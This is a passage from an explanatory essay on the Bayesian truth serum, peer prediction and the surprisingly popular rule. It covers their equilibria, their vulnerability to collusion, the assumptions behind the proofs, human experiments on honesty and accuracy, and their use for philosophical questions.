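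Choosing an answer therefore amounts to submitting a forecast. If a respondent says *j*, the scheme in effect computes, for each colleague, what someone with both signal *j* and the colleague's signal would believe about the vote, and scores that belief with the logarithmic rule. It then subtracts a term for what the colleague already believed, which the respondent cannot influence. Suppose her real signal is *i*. If she also knew the colleague's signal, her beliefs would be those the scheme computes when she says *i*. The logarithmic rule gives her the best expected score for stating her real beliefs, so she should say *i*. This is true whatever the colleague's signal is, so saying *i* is also best on average when she doesn't know that signal.

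The truth serum works without an answer key because it turns an opinion on an uncheckable question into a forecast of the vote, which the organiser can check.

By the same argument, an honest respondent never expects a negative information score. Her expected score is how much her signal would improve her colleagues' forecasts, and a real signal cannot make a forecast worse on average.

### Other equilibria and collusion

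Honesty is not the only equilibrium. If everyone says "yes" whatever they believe, and predicts that everyone will, all scores are zero. Someone who says "no" instead gains nothing, at least under the convention that an answer scores zero if nobody predicted it and almost nobody gave it.

Prelec's second result is that no other equilibrium gives higher expected information scores than truth-telling. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) explains this through mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. It shows that the truth serum and several related methods pay people for the mutual information between reports. A respondent who misreports processes her signal before reporting it, which can destroy information but cannot create it. In the Philadelphia model,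 a respondent who does not yet know her own signal expects an information score of about +0.06 if everybody is honest, and zero if everybody says "yes".

However, the group's average total score is (1 − *α*) times its average information score. When *α* is 1, the average total is therefore zero in every equilibrium, and this advantage disappears. An organiser who wants honesty to be the most profitable equilibrium for the group should choose an *α* below 1.

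In another equilibrium, everyone who believes "yes" says "no", everyone who believes "no" says "yes", and all of them swap their predictions to match. This relabelling pays everyone exactly as much as honesty. Cvitanić and colleagues show that in the zero-sum version the only strict equilibria, meaning those in which anyone who deviates does worse, are truth-telling and relabelled versions of it. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no method can make truth-telling pay strictly more than relabelling if the organiser does not know the respondents' prior. In the Philadelphia case, an organiser who knows nothing about the subject could not tell the relabelled reports from honest answers to the question "Is the capital somewhere other than Philadelphia?"

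Relabelling isn't much of a practical threat, since strangers would have to agree on it and would gain nothing. Collusion over predictions is more worrying. Suppose *α* is 1 and all the yes voters in the Philadelphia model agree to predict a 50% yes vote instead of 86%. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" falls from 81% to 56%, so "yes" becomes surprisingly common. Each yes voter's total score rises from −0.31 to +0.11, and each no voter's falls from +0.61 to −0.22. The surprisingly popular rule would also wrongly pick "yes", since the actual yes share of 67% would exceed the average prediction of 57%.

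Each conspirator would do even better by secretly going back to predicting 86%. Her prediction has almost no effect on her own information score, and 86% is still her best estimate of the vote. The truth serum therefore protects the vote predictions from people who act alone to make money. It gives less protection against a faction whose members trust each other, or who care more about which answer wins than about the payment.

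### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the group is so large that one person's report makes no difference. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example with three people in which someone can expect a higher score for lying than for honesty. Each person has either a high or a low signal, and someone with a high signal believes there is a 76% chance that another person has one too. She expects a score of −0.45 for honesty and +0.30 for lying, whereas in a large group she would expect +0.19 for honesty and −0.24 for lying.

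This happens because the formula estimates the vote shares without the respondent's own answer or that of the colleague whose prediction it uses, which leaves only one answer. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, Prelec's version for finite groups smooths this answer into a share of either 1/3 or 2/3. Even if the answer is "high", the estimated share is only 67%, less than the predicted 76%, so "high" looks surprisingly rare. The problem goes away in a large enough group, but how large depends on the respondents' prior, which the organiser does not know. Witkowski and Parkes also point out that a respondent who predicts 0% or 100% can receive an unlimited penalty.

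The proof also assumes a common prior. Suppose a vegetarian at a conference is sure that 10% of the participants are vegetarian, but believes the others will all predict 20%. She expects an information score of ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2), or −0.69, for telling the truth, and ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8), or +0.12, for claiming to eat meat. With a common prior she could not hold these beliefs, because an honest respondent would never expect a negative information score. But a real respondent can easily think that others overestimate how common her answer is, and she then expects the truth serum to pay her more for hiding it.

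Conditional independence is also needed. Goel, Reeves and Pennock (2009), in *Collective Revelation*, call independent evidence the most stringent assumption behind their own payment scheme, and note that earlier schemes also relied on it. Their example is three coins in a row. Alice sees the first two, Bob sees the last two, and each honestly reports one head and one tail. The coins could be heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-tails, and it is impossible to tell which from the reports because Alice and Bob both saw the middle coin.

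Another assumption is that respondents care only about their average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* calls this assumption often undesirable and sometimes unrealistic, and develops schemes that keep people honest as long as they prefer higher scores to lower ones. A simpler remedy is to pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. A higher score then means a better chance of winning, which even people who dislike risk want to maximize.

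### The art exhibition

Prelec's remaining assumption is that two people share an opinion if and only if they draw the same inference about everyone else. This can fail if people with the same opinion draw different inferences, or if people with different opinions draw the same one.

People with different opinions may draw the same inference about how others will answer. If a survey asks whether respondents were born on an even day of the month, they will all predict that just under half will say yes, whatever their own birthday is. Neither answer will be surprisingly common, so honest respondents and liars will both score about zero.

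The opposite failure is more harmful, because people who share an opinion but draw different inferences may gain by lying. Prelec's 2004 paper gives the example of an art exhibition visited by experts and laymen. The numbers used here are invented. Half of the visitors are experts, and exhibitions are either crowd-pleasing or demanding, with both kinds equally common.

| Share of visitors who like the show | Crowd-pleasing show | Demanding show |
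|---|---|---|
| Laymen | 60% | 40% |
| Experts | 20% | 80% |
| All visitors | 40% | 60% |

A layman who likes the show should conclude that it is probably crowd-pleasing, and therefore that most visitors dislike it. If everyone else is honest, he expects an information score of −0.05 for saying that he liked it and +0.02 for saying that he didn't, so he does better by lying. An expert who likes the show should conclude that it is probably demanding and that most visitors like it, so she does better by being honest.

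Asking about expertise as well fixes this. Respondents then choose among four answers, such as "I am a layman and I liked it", and everyone who truthfully gives the same answer draws the same inference. The layman now expects +0.02 for telling the truth and a loss for any of the three lies.

An organiser can use this remedy only if she knows which differences between respondents matter. If visitors' inferences also depended on their age or on whether they had met the artist, she would have to ask about those too. Each extra distinction multiplies the number of answers whose shares respondents have to predict.

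### Peer prediction and its relatives

The truth serum belongs to a family of methods called *peer prediction*, which score a report by how well it helps predict other people's reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, introduced the method that gave the family its name. They had in mind product reviews, where buyers may prefer to be nice or not bother to form a careful opinion.

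In one example of peer prediction, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good one satisfies 85% of buyers and a poor one 45%. A dissatisfied buyer thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied, so if she were paid for agreeing with that buyer, she would be tempted to report that she was satisfied too. The organiser instead uses her report to calculate the probability that another buyer was satisfied, which is 54% if she reports dissatisfaction and 71% if she reports satisfaction. He then uses a proper scoring rule to score this probability against the other buyer's report. With the logarithmic rule, the dissatisfied buyer expects a higher score if she tells the truth (−0.69) than if she lies (−0.75).

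Reviewers do not have to predict anything, but the organiser can do the calculation only if he knows the common prior, which here consists of the chance that a product is good and the satisfaction rates for good and poor products. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these from past reviews. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes object that past reviews will give the right prior only if the reviewers were honest without the scheme, in which case nobody needs it.

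Peer prediction also has a worse problem with uninformative equilibria than the truth serum does. If every buyer reports satisfaction regardless of experience, each one scores ln 0.71, or about −0.34, well above the honest average of about −0.63. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) modifies the payments so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other, but the organiser still has to know the prior, and the analysis covers only two signals.

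All of these methods require each person's signal to help predict other people's signals. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a proposed scheme for honest grading that failed because it lacked this link. The scheme scored each grader against a quantity that was, by construction, independent of her own impression of the work, so grading honestly earned her no more than always giving the same grade.

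#### Small groups

The *robust Bayesian truth serum* of Witkowski and Parkes works for any group of three or more if there are only two possible answers. It asks for the same two reports as Prelec's version. To score a respondent's answer, the organiser takes another respondent's vote prediction and moves it up if she says "high" and down if she says "low". The size of the move is the distance from the prediction to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. The organiser then scores the adjusted prediction as a forecast of a third respondent's answer.

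In the three-person example, suppose the colleague has a low signal and predicts that 34% will say "high". The respondent's answer moves this prediction to either 68% or 0%. With a high signal, she would predict 66% if she knew that the colleague had a low one, so she prefers 68% and says "high". The scheme uses a quadratic scoring rule because it always makes people prefer the available forecast closest to their own belief. Her expected score for the answer is 0.79 if she is honest and 0.66 if she lies. Every total score lies between 0 and 2, which limits the penalties.

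The respondents must still share a prior. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* removes this requirement by asking each person for a prediction before and after her experience. A hotel site could ask a traveller at booking how likely another guest is to recommend the hotel, and ask again after her stay. If her estimate rises, the site infers that she liked the hotel. Both estimates are forecasts of another guest's report, so she has a reason to make them carefully, and she doesn't need to know what anyone else believed beforehand. The method doesn't work for opinion polls, because people already have their opinions when the survey begins.

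#### Other ways to judge an answer

*Choice matching* replaces the information score. In the version that Cvitanić (2023) presents, a respondent receives part of her own prediction score and part of the average prediction score of the other people who gave her answer. Choosing an answer is then like choosing a team. A yes voter in the Philadelphia model expects an 86% yes vote, so she wants to join the yes voters, who also predict 86%. This is easier to explain to respondents than the logarithms in the information score.

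Other methods don't ask people to predict the vote. *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) lists one, Aurélien Baillon's Bayesian markets, in which people trade an asset whose value is the share of yes answers. Someone whose answer is yes tends to expect a higher share than someone whose answer is no, so a person's willingness to buy reveals her answer. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) asks only for an answer, but assumes limits on how a signal may change a respondent's beliefs.

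An organiser with many similar questions needs neither the prior nor the predictions. Kong and Schoenebeck describe a method by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh that pays people for the correlation between their answers. Suppose two workers are asked whether each of a hundred pictures contains a cat, and both always answer "no". They agree on every picture, but their answers are not correlated, so they earn nothing. Kong and Schoenebeck extend this method and show that, with enough questions, honesty maximises a worker's expected payment whatever the others do. However, the questions must be alike in advance, as pictures from one collection are, and the method cannot be used for a single question, such as one about the capital of Pennsylvania.

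Goel and colleagues note that the truth serum also ignores differences in how much evidence people have. Their method asks each person for an estimate and how it would change given some imaginary new evidence. People who have already seen more evidence will change their estimates less, so the organiser can work out how much weight to give each person. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2023) proposes a market that combines people's information into one forecast without the outcome ever being known, again assuming conditional independence. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models.

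The main methods replace the missing answer key in different ways:

| Method | What each person reports | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | An answer | A common prior that the organiser knows |
| Bayesian truth serum | An answer and a vote prediction | A common prior and a large group |
| Robust truth serum | An answer and a vote prediction | A common prior and only two answers |
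| Predictions before and after | Two predictions | Access to people before they have their signals, and only two answers |
| Correlated answers | Many answers | Many similar questions |
| Collective revelation | An estimate and a revised estimate | A common prior that the organiser knows |

The truth serum is one of the few options for a single question on which people already have opinions and about which the organiser knows little. Unlike with most related methods, its scores also give some indication of who knows most.

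### Honest answers and true answers

Prelec's third result is that, in the truth-telling equilibrium of the zero-sum version, a respondent's total score is the logarithm of the probability she gives to the actual distribution of opinions, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. In the Philadelphia model, people who vote no give the actual world 2.5 times the probability that people who vote yes give it. Their total score is therefore higher by ln 2.5, or 0.92 (+0.61 compared with −0.31).

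The proof again uses Bayes' rule. A no voter's total score depends partly on the share she predicts for each answer and partly on the share other people predict for hers. When we combine these parts, everything cancels except the actual share of "no" divided by the share expected before anyone had a signal. This ratio is the prediction-normalised vote from the previous section. The total scores are therefore the logarithms of the prediction-normalised votes, shifted so that they average zero.

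The truth serum recovers the ranking from one answer and one set of predicted shares per respondent. The organiser could instead try to get the same ranking by asking everyone for the probability of each possible result, for example a yes share of 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, but that would be a lot of work for respondents.

Cvitanić and colleagues show that any scheme must rank people in the same order as Prelec's formula if it keeps them honest and its equilibrium payments depend on the probabilities they give to the distribution that actually occurs. Otherwise, a respondent who gave that distribution a higher probability could score lower than people who gave it a lower probability, and she would do better to imitate them. Under some further conditions, the payments must also be logarithmic.

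The ranking shows who was least surprised by the vote, and they may not be the people who were right about the question. For example, Cvitanić and colleagues consider economists who are asked whether inflation will exceed some level this year. Those who best predict how many of their colleagues will say "yes" may not be the ones who best predict inflation. Prelec said in a 2019 talk that the scores rank people by the probability they give to the truth if the distribution of opinions contains enough information to determine which answer is true.

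The Philadelphia model satisfies this condition because each possible vote share corresponds to one answer. The condition fails in the misprinted atlas example, where the atlas's few readers would honestly say that Pittsburgh is the capital and would receive the highest information scores for a false answer.

For many surveys this doesn't matter. The title of Prelec's 2004 paper refers to "subjective data", and his later talk gives the example of asking people whether they have had more than twenty sexual partners in the past year. The true answer varies between respondents and each knows her own, so if everyone is honest, the organiser gets a true answer from each of them. But when a question has the same answer for everybody, like the one about Philadelphia, honest respondents can still disagree, and then at least some of them must be wrong.

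## Experiments on honesty and accuracy in people

The proofs behind the truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule assume ideal respondents, but real people fall short of the ideal. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, doubt that people have a prior belief separate from their own preference. They also note that people who give the same answer often make very different vote predictions, which the theory does not allow. Only experiments can show whether the truth serum makes real people more honest and whether their surprisingly popular answers are usually right.

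### Recognising things that do not exist

Honesty is hard to measure when only the respondent knows whether she is telling the truth. Weaver and Prelec addressed this problem with a questionnaire that mixed real names and terms with invented ones. Someone who claims to recognise an invented item must be lying, careless or mistaken.

In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, 133 people at two universities said whether they recognised each of 72 items, 24 of which were made up, and predicted how many others would claim to recognise it. The researchers told some participants that a scoring method from the journal *Science* rewarded honest answers, and that the top-scoring third of them would get $25 each. They asked the others to be honest, and gave $25 each to a randomly chosen third. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason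 to lie.

The second experiment, with 117 students and 60 items, made the incentives more direct. People in the truth serum groups earned or lost money on each item in proportion to the information score of their answer, and after each answer they saw what "yes" and "no" had been worth. The reward for claiming to recognise an item rose to 25 cents. These are the shares of items that people claimed to recognise:

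| | No truth serum | No truth serum, paid to claim | Truth serum | Truth serum, paid to claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| First experiment, invented items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment, real items | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |
| Second experiment, invented items | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum lowered false claims from 20% to 14% in the first experiment and from 24% to 13% in the second. It also cancelled nearly all the effect of paying people to exaggerate. Claims about real items hardly changed, so people weren't just saying "no" more often to everything.

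Honest answers also earned higher information scores. With the truth serum and no pay for claiming, people in the first experiment scored an average of −0.99 for claiming an invented item and +0.34 for denying it, although the formula uses no information about which items are real. But when Weaver and Prelec applied the formula to answers from people who had been paid to claim items without the truth serum, claiming an invented item scored +0.23 and denying it only +0.08. Honesty is the best policy under the truth serum if everyone else is honest, and these people were not. Weaver and Prelec suggest that the people paid to claim items had persuaded themselves they weren't exaggerating, and so underestimated how much others would. An organiser therefore can't rely on information scores to identify liars after an ordinary survey.

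The truth serum also does little to prevent sincere mistakes. In the second experiment, among people who answered under the truth serum and were not paid for claiming to know items, 54% said they knew the invented grammatical term "interjunction", and 43% said they knew the invented film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*. Both closely resembled something real.

Weaver and Prelec then compared the truth serum with a solemn oath. All 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they claimed. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed 52% of the invented items, while those with the truth serum claimed 21%.

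In Weaver and Prelec's last experiment, 114 people voted on whether each of them should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical, since people tend to exaggerate their generosity when no real money is at stake. Adding the truth serum to the hypothetical vote brought support down to 47%. The four groups averaged fewer than 30 people each, so these percentages are rough. Weaver and Prelec also note that an earlier experiment by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee, in which people valued goods in a similar way, removed only part of the exaggeration.

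### Coins, dice and confessions

Researchers can also detect lying by asking people to report random events whose odds are known. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to flip a coin five times and report the results, paying them a cent for each head they reported. The 2,032 people in the control group reported heads 57% of the time. Another 1,822 people, the truth serum group, read that an algorithm would score their truthfulness and that the top third would get 50 cents. They reported heads 53% of the time. If nobody reported a head as a tail, the control group reported about 14% of its tails as heads, and the truth serum group about 6%.

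People presumably cheated less because they believed an algorithm could tell if they lied. The scoring formula cannot explain this improvement. An honest person learns nothing from a coin toss, as from a birthday, about how others will answer. In an honest group, either answer would therefore have an information score of about zero, and the extra cent would still be a reason to lie.

Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also predicted that others would report more heads, and they took this as support for the truth serum's main assumption. But the same pattern would appear if people who cheat expect others to cheat too.

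A second experiment, with dice, tested the effect of showing people their scores separately from the effect of telling them about the algorithm. About 3,000 people each reported five rolls and earned a cent for every point. One group heard nothing about truthfulness, another heard about the algorithm, and a third also saw the current information score beside each option. Both truth serum groups reported rolls closer to those of fair dice than the control group, though all three groups still reported too many high numbers. The group that saw the scores came closest, but for individual rolls it did not differ significantly from the group that only heard about the algorithm. Frank and colleagues concede that the version with hidden scores may work purely as a threat, and that the threat of an angry god might work as well. Higher pay alone did not make the control groups more honest.

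The best-known use of the truth serum is a 2012 survey about misconduct in psychology. The researchers emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities and got 2,155 responses. They asked about ten questionable practices, and for each one the respondents said whether they had ever done it and estimated how many colleagues had. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not pay people according to their scores. Instead they promised some respondents a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice, which would be larger if the answers were more truthful. For the rest, the donation did not depend on the answers. The table shows how many people admitted to five of the practices:

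| Practice | Ordinary donation | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as one predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Not reporting all the conditions of a study | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Not reporting everything a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |

Hardly anyone would falsely admit to these practices, so more admissions probably mean more honesty. But after correction for ten comparisons, admission rates differed significantly between the groups only for stopping data collection early and rewriting predictions. The truth serum raised admissions most, in proportional terms, for the practices that respondents found hardest to defend, as one would expect if people had been hiding them. However, that pattern depends heavily on data falsification,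 which very few people in either group admitted to.

The respondents never saw a score, so this experiment also tested what happens when people hear that honesty will pay.

### Does the scoring itself make people honest?

If the announcement alone makes people answer honestly, then the mathematics of the truth serum is unnecessary for honesty, and any impressive-sounding algorithm would work as well. However, the announcement would stop working once people learned that it was false.

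Weaver and Prelec tested the payments without the announcement. They gave 27 people the questionnaire of real and invented items and told them only that their earnings would depend on their own responses and those of earlier participants. They didn't mention honesty, explain the scoring or ask for predictions. After each item, participants saw what each answer earned, based on scores from the previous experiment.

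Over the whole questionnaire, these people claimed 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for the earlier control group and 13% for people who had heard about the truth serum. But they made fewer false claims as they went along, and in the last quarter they made the fewest of the three groups, although only the difference from the control group was significant.

So the payments can change behaviour by themselves. But the experiment was small and depended on dozens of similar items with feedback after each one. Participants may have learned only that claiming to know unfamiliar names loses money. Someone who answers a single question about her opinions has no chance to learn from feedback in this way.

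Philipp Schoenegger proposed using the truth serum in experimental philosophy, a field that surveys people's judgements about thought experiments and philosophical claims. Much of this research recruits people online, who earn the most per hour by rushing. In an experiment with 402 participants, Schoenegger found that the truth serum changed the distribution of answers to four of seven items. The experiment could not show that the answers had improved, because nobody knows the honest distribution.

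Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to repeat the result in a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan of a study before the researchers collect any data. They asked 706 people how far they agreed with seven items about matters such as torture, determinism and the nature of truth. Each person was in one of four groups:

- 178 people received a flat fee.
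- 185 people could also earn a £1 bonus for "quality" responses.
- 173 people predicted others' answers alongside their own, with no bonus.
- 170 people had the full truth serum, with predictions, the announcement about honesty and a possible £1 bonus.

The flat-fee and quality-bonus groups also made predictions, but only after giving all their own answers. This kept the workload equal without letting the predictions influence the answers.

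The truth serum group did not differ significantly from the flat-fee group on any of the seven items. The closest was an item about modesty, with a p-value of 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007. This is weaker evidence of an effect than it seems, because the test treats the flat-fee group's answers as exact and so counts some chance variation in that group as a real difference. With groups of this size, the test would find a significant difference roughly one time in six even if the truth serum had no effect. Schoenegger's original experiment used the same kind of test. When Schoenegger and Verheyen used a test that allows for chance in both groups, they found no significant differences between any of their four conditions. They do not rule out an effect too small for their study to detect.

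Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, ran another registered report, on opinions that people might want to hide. They asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They expected the truth serum to increase agreement, on the theory that people conceal such views, but it reduced agreement. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average was 25.0 in the control group and about 23 in the two groups with the truth serum.

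One of those groups received its first bonuses halfway through, to show that the researchers could score answers and would pay. This made no significant difference, so distrust of the promised payment may not be the problem, though the bonuses took up to two days to arrive.

It isn't clear whether people became less honest. Neville and Williams consider two explanations. Participants who heard that an algorithm was monitoring them may have given the answers they thought researchers wanted, or the truth serum may have made them think harder and reject statements they would otherwise have agreed with by reflex. Either way, the result doesn't support using the truth serum to uncover unpopular opinions.

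These experiments differ in what people could gain by lying. In the experiments with coins, dice and payments for recognising names, people could earn money by misreporting a simple fact, and they lied less when they heard that honesty would earn them more. In the two registered reports, people gave opinions on a scale. They could earn money by misreporting those only through the truth serum, and nobody saw a score after answering. The truth serum has little to correct when people have no clear reason to lie, and perhaps no settled opinion either.

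Explaining the scoring in full, so that people needn't take the promise on trust, can backfire. *Belief Elicitation* reports an experiment with another rule, the binarized scoring rule, which rewards people for stating their true probabilities. Participants received a known probability to report and full information about the incentives, yet more than 40% of their reports were wrong. Only 15% consistently told the truth. The truth serum's formula is harder to explain than most, since it involves logarithms and other people's predictions. Lehmann suggests that simple, intuitive schemes may be easier to test and use.

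### Capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on questions with known answers in seven studies:

| Subject | Questions | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 50 | 51 business students at MIT |
| State capitals | 50 | 32 Princeton students |
| State capitals | 50 | 33 members of the MIT community |
| General knowledge | 80 | 39 workers on Mechanical Turk |
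| Skin lesions | 80 | 25 dermatologists |
| Art prices | 90 | 20 graduate students with no training in art |
| Art prices | 90 | 20 art professionals |

The total is 490 items but only 300 different questions, because three groups answered the same questions about capitals and two groups judged the same artworks. Every question had two possible answers or was reduced to two. For example, the dermatologists judged whether a lesion was benign or malignant, which a biopsy had already established.

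Across all the items, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, a highly significant difference.

Some of the studies also asked people how confident they were, which allowed a comparison with methods that use confidence. One of these weights each vote by the voter's confidence. Another picks the answer whose supporters are the most confident on average. On the items with confidence data, the rule's errors compared as follows:

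| Alternative method | Reduction in errors | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35.8% | Yes |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 24.2% | Yes |
| Highest average confidence | 22.2% | No |

Prelec and colleagues report 290 of these items, but the three studies they list as measuring confidence contain only 210 questions in total. The 22.2% improvement could easily be due to chance, so these data do not establish that asking for predictions is better than trusting the more confident side.

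How much the rule helped also varied by subject. It made 48% fewer errors than the majority vote on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge.

The capitals questions suit the rule unusually well. Each named the largest city in a state and asked whether it was the capital. People who don't know the answer are likely to go by the city's fame and say "yes". People who know the capital is somewhere else can easily guess that many others will make this mistake.

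The real answers about Philadelphia resembled the invented ones in the model. Most people wrongly said "yes" and expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said "no" expected to be in the minority, so the rule chose "no". For Columbia, the two sides' predictions were roughly symmetrical, and the rule kept the majority's correct answer.

### How the rule lowered the bar for expensive art

In the art studies, respondents put each work into one of four price ranges and predicted how many people in their group would price it above $30,000. Under majority voting, a work was classed as expensive only if more than half of the group priced it above $30,000, which seldom happened even for works that really were expensive. Respondents expected few "expensive" votes, so under the surprisingly popular rule a work needed only about 25% of the votes to be classed as expensive, instead of 50%.

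Lowering the threshold for calling a work expensive from more than half the votes to more than a quarter can make a large difference. Suppose 20 professionals vote independently, each with a 30% chance of voting "expensive" when the work is expensive. More than half of them will vote "expensive" less than 2% of the time, but more than a quarter will do so 58% of the time. The lower threshold also risks misclassifying cheap works as expensive, but if each professional has a 10% chance of making that mistake, more than a quarter will do so only about 1% of the time.

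The organiser could have set the threshold at 25% herself only if she already knew that was the right level. The rule derives the threshold from the respondents' own predictions, so she doesn't need to know any prices.

Prelec and colleagues checked for bias by estimating how often each method would classify a work priced at exactly $30,000 as expensive. An unbiased method should do so half of the time. Majority voting was strongly biased towards "cheap", while the surprisingly popular rule removed the bias. The rule also distinguished expensive works from cheap ones as well as the best individuals in each group did, which is useful because an organiser without an answer key does not know who those individuals are. Fourteen of the 20 professionals could tell expensive works from cheap ones better than chance, compared with 5 of the 20 students.

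### Why trivia questions went less well

For the general-knowledge study, Prelec and colleagues first tested 150 true-or-false statements on other people, then chose 80 so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. The rule should therefore have had many wrong majorities to correct. Ordinary quizzes would probably have fewer, so any method would have less to correct.

The rule missed most of these opportunities because of the vote predictions. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia questions, compared with only 22% of questions in the other studies.

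When predictions are near 50%, the rule can correct only narrow wrong majorities. It picks the minority's answer only if that answer gets a larger share of the votes than the group predicted. If the group predicts at least 40%, the minority must therefore have between 40% and 50% of the votes. In the trial run, for example, only 10% of people gave the right answer to "Japan has the world's highest life expectancy." The rule would have picked that answer only if the group had predicted that fewer than 10% of people would give it.

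With 39 respondents, chance alone typically moves a close vote by about 8 percentage points. So if the group predicts 47% for an answer and it gets 49%, the 2-point gap is very weak evidence that the answer is right.

The predictions may have bunched because the workers didn't try very hard. They took an average of 17 seconds to give an answer, a confidence level and a prediction, and they received a flat fee of $5, whereas two of the three capitals studies paid a bonus for accurate predictions. Or the questions may have made prediction harder, since it is harder to guess how many people know the official language of Mozambique than how many think Philadelphia is a state capital. We can't tell which explanation is right from this experiment, because the only study with Mechanical Turk workers was also the only one with general-knowledge questions.

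### When the rule beats the majority

The rule can improve on a majority vote only if the majority is wrong and some of the others have good evidence for the right answer. Prelec and colleagues' simulations suggest that larger majorities are more likely to be right. Under their assumptions, a majority of 90% was right about 90% of the time, while a majority of 55% was right little more than half the time. For questions about the future, there may be no well-informed minority. Before a close football match, for example, there may be no experts who know the winner, only people with slightly better or worse guesses.

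An expert minority must also get more votes than the group predicts. It helps if the experts expect to be outvoted, as the people who knew that Philadelphia isn't the capital did. How much this matters depends on the majority. Suppose 30% of a group give the right answer. The experts' own predictions then have to stay below a limit that depends on what the majority predicts:

| Share that the majority predicts for the experts' answer | The rule picks the experts' answer if they predict less than |
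|---|---|
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 7% |

If the majority has hardly considered the experts' answer and predicts that only 10% of people will choose it, the experts can greatly overestimate their own support and their answer will still win. If the majority predicts 30%, the experts must underestimate their support to win. At 40% they have almost no chance, because they would have to expect nearly everyone to disagree with them. Majorities that guess near 50% therefore harm the method most, whether they do so out of laziness or because they think the question is controversial.

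An organiser can check without an answer key whether the predictions bunch near 50%, whether the two sides predict different votes, and whether the surprise gap is large compared with chance variation. If the predictions look poor, she can pay for accurate predictions or ask a larger group. But she cannot tell whether a surprisingly large minority is right or, like the readers of the misprinted atlas, shares a mistake.

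## What the methods assume about a philosophical question

Nobody can count the surprisingly popular rule's errors on a question such as whether there are moral facts, so anyone who trusts its answer needs an argument. The following one restates the assumptions of the two-world proof for a philosophical question:

1. The question has a correct answer.
2. Respondents can reason about how opinion would look if each answer were correct.
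3. They share a common prior.
4. Once the truth is fixed, one respondent's opinion tells nothing further about another's.
5. A view gets more support if it is true than if it is false.
6. Predictions go wrong because respondents are unsure of the truth, and not because they misjudge their colleagues.

Therefore, a view that gets more support than the group predicted is probably true.

If the premises hold, the group will underestimate the support for a true view, as in the proof. Bayes' rule guarantees that true views get more support among ideal respondents. Philosophers are not ideal respondents, so for them this is a separate premise that needs its own defence.

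### 1. The question has a correct answer

Philosophers have settled few of their big questions. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. By 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven more, while philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's.

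Philosophical questions may have no true answers to agree on. Chalmers describes objective truth as "a sort of magnet for convergence", without which we should expect opinion to stay scattered. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that some philosophers have responded to worries about progress by saying that philosophical questions are not truth-apt, meaning their answers are neither true nor false. If they are right, a surprisingly popular answer is just one that more people hold than respondents predicted on average.

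Chalmers has some sympathy with this explanation for ethics and parts of metaphysics, but doubts that it covers all of philosophy. Someone who denies that there are moral facts still gives what she takes to be a true answer to the question of whether there are any. Disagreement may also have other causes. Chalmers thinks that ideal reasoners could answer many of the hardest questions, even though we haven't yet. Dellsen, Lawler and Norton similarly warn in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress* against confusing whether philosophers have made progress with whether anyone can tell that they have. Disagreement is therefore only weak evidence that a question has no correct answer.

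A question can also have more than one correct answer. David Chalmers suspects that disputes about free will are partly verbal, with each side meaning something different by "free will" and being right in its own sense. A surprisingly popular "yes" might then show only that one way of using the words is more common than people thought. The organiser can reduce this risk by defining the terms and offering a statement and its negation, so that one of the two has to be right. Many survey questions in philosophy don't do this. In *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014), a survey of professional philosophers, David Bourget and Chalmers found that specialists in a subject were more likely than other philosophers to reject the answers on offer.

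### 2. Respondents can imagine the other answer being correct

Philadelphia could easily still be the capital of Pennsylvania. It was the capital until 1799, and the legislature might have stayed. So it makes sense to ask how people would vote if it were the capital, and the proof requires an answer to that question.

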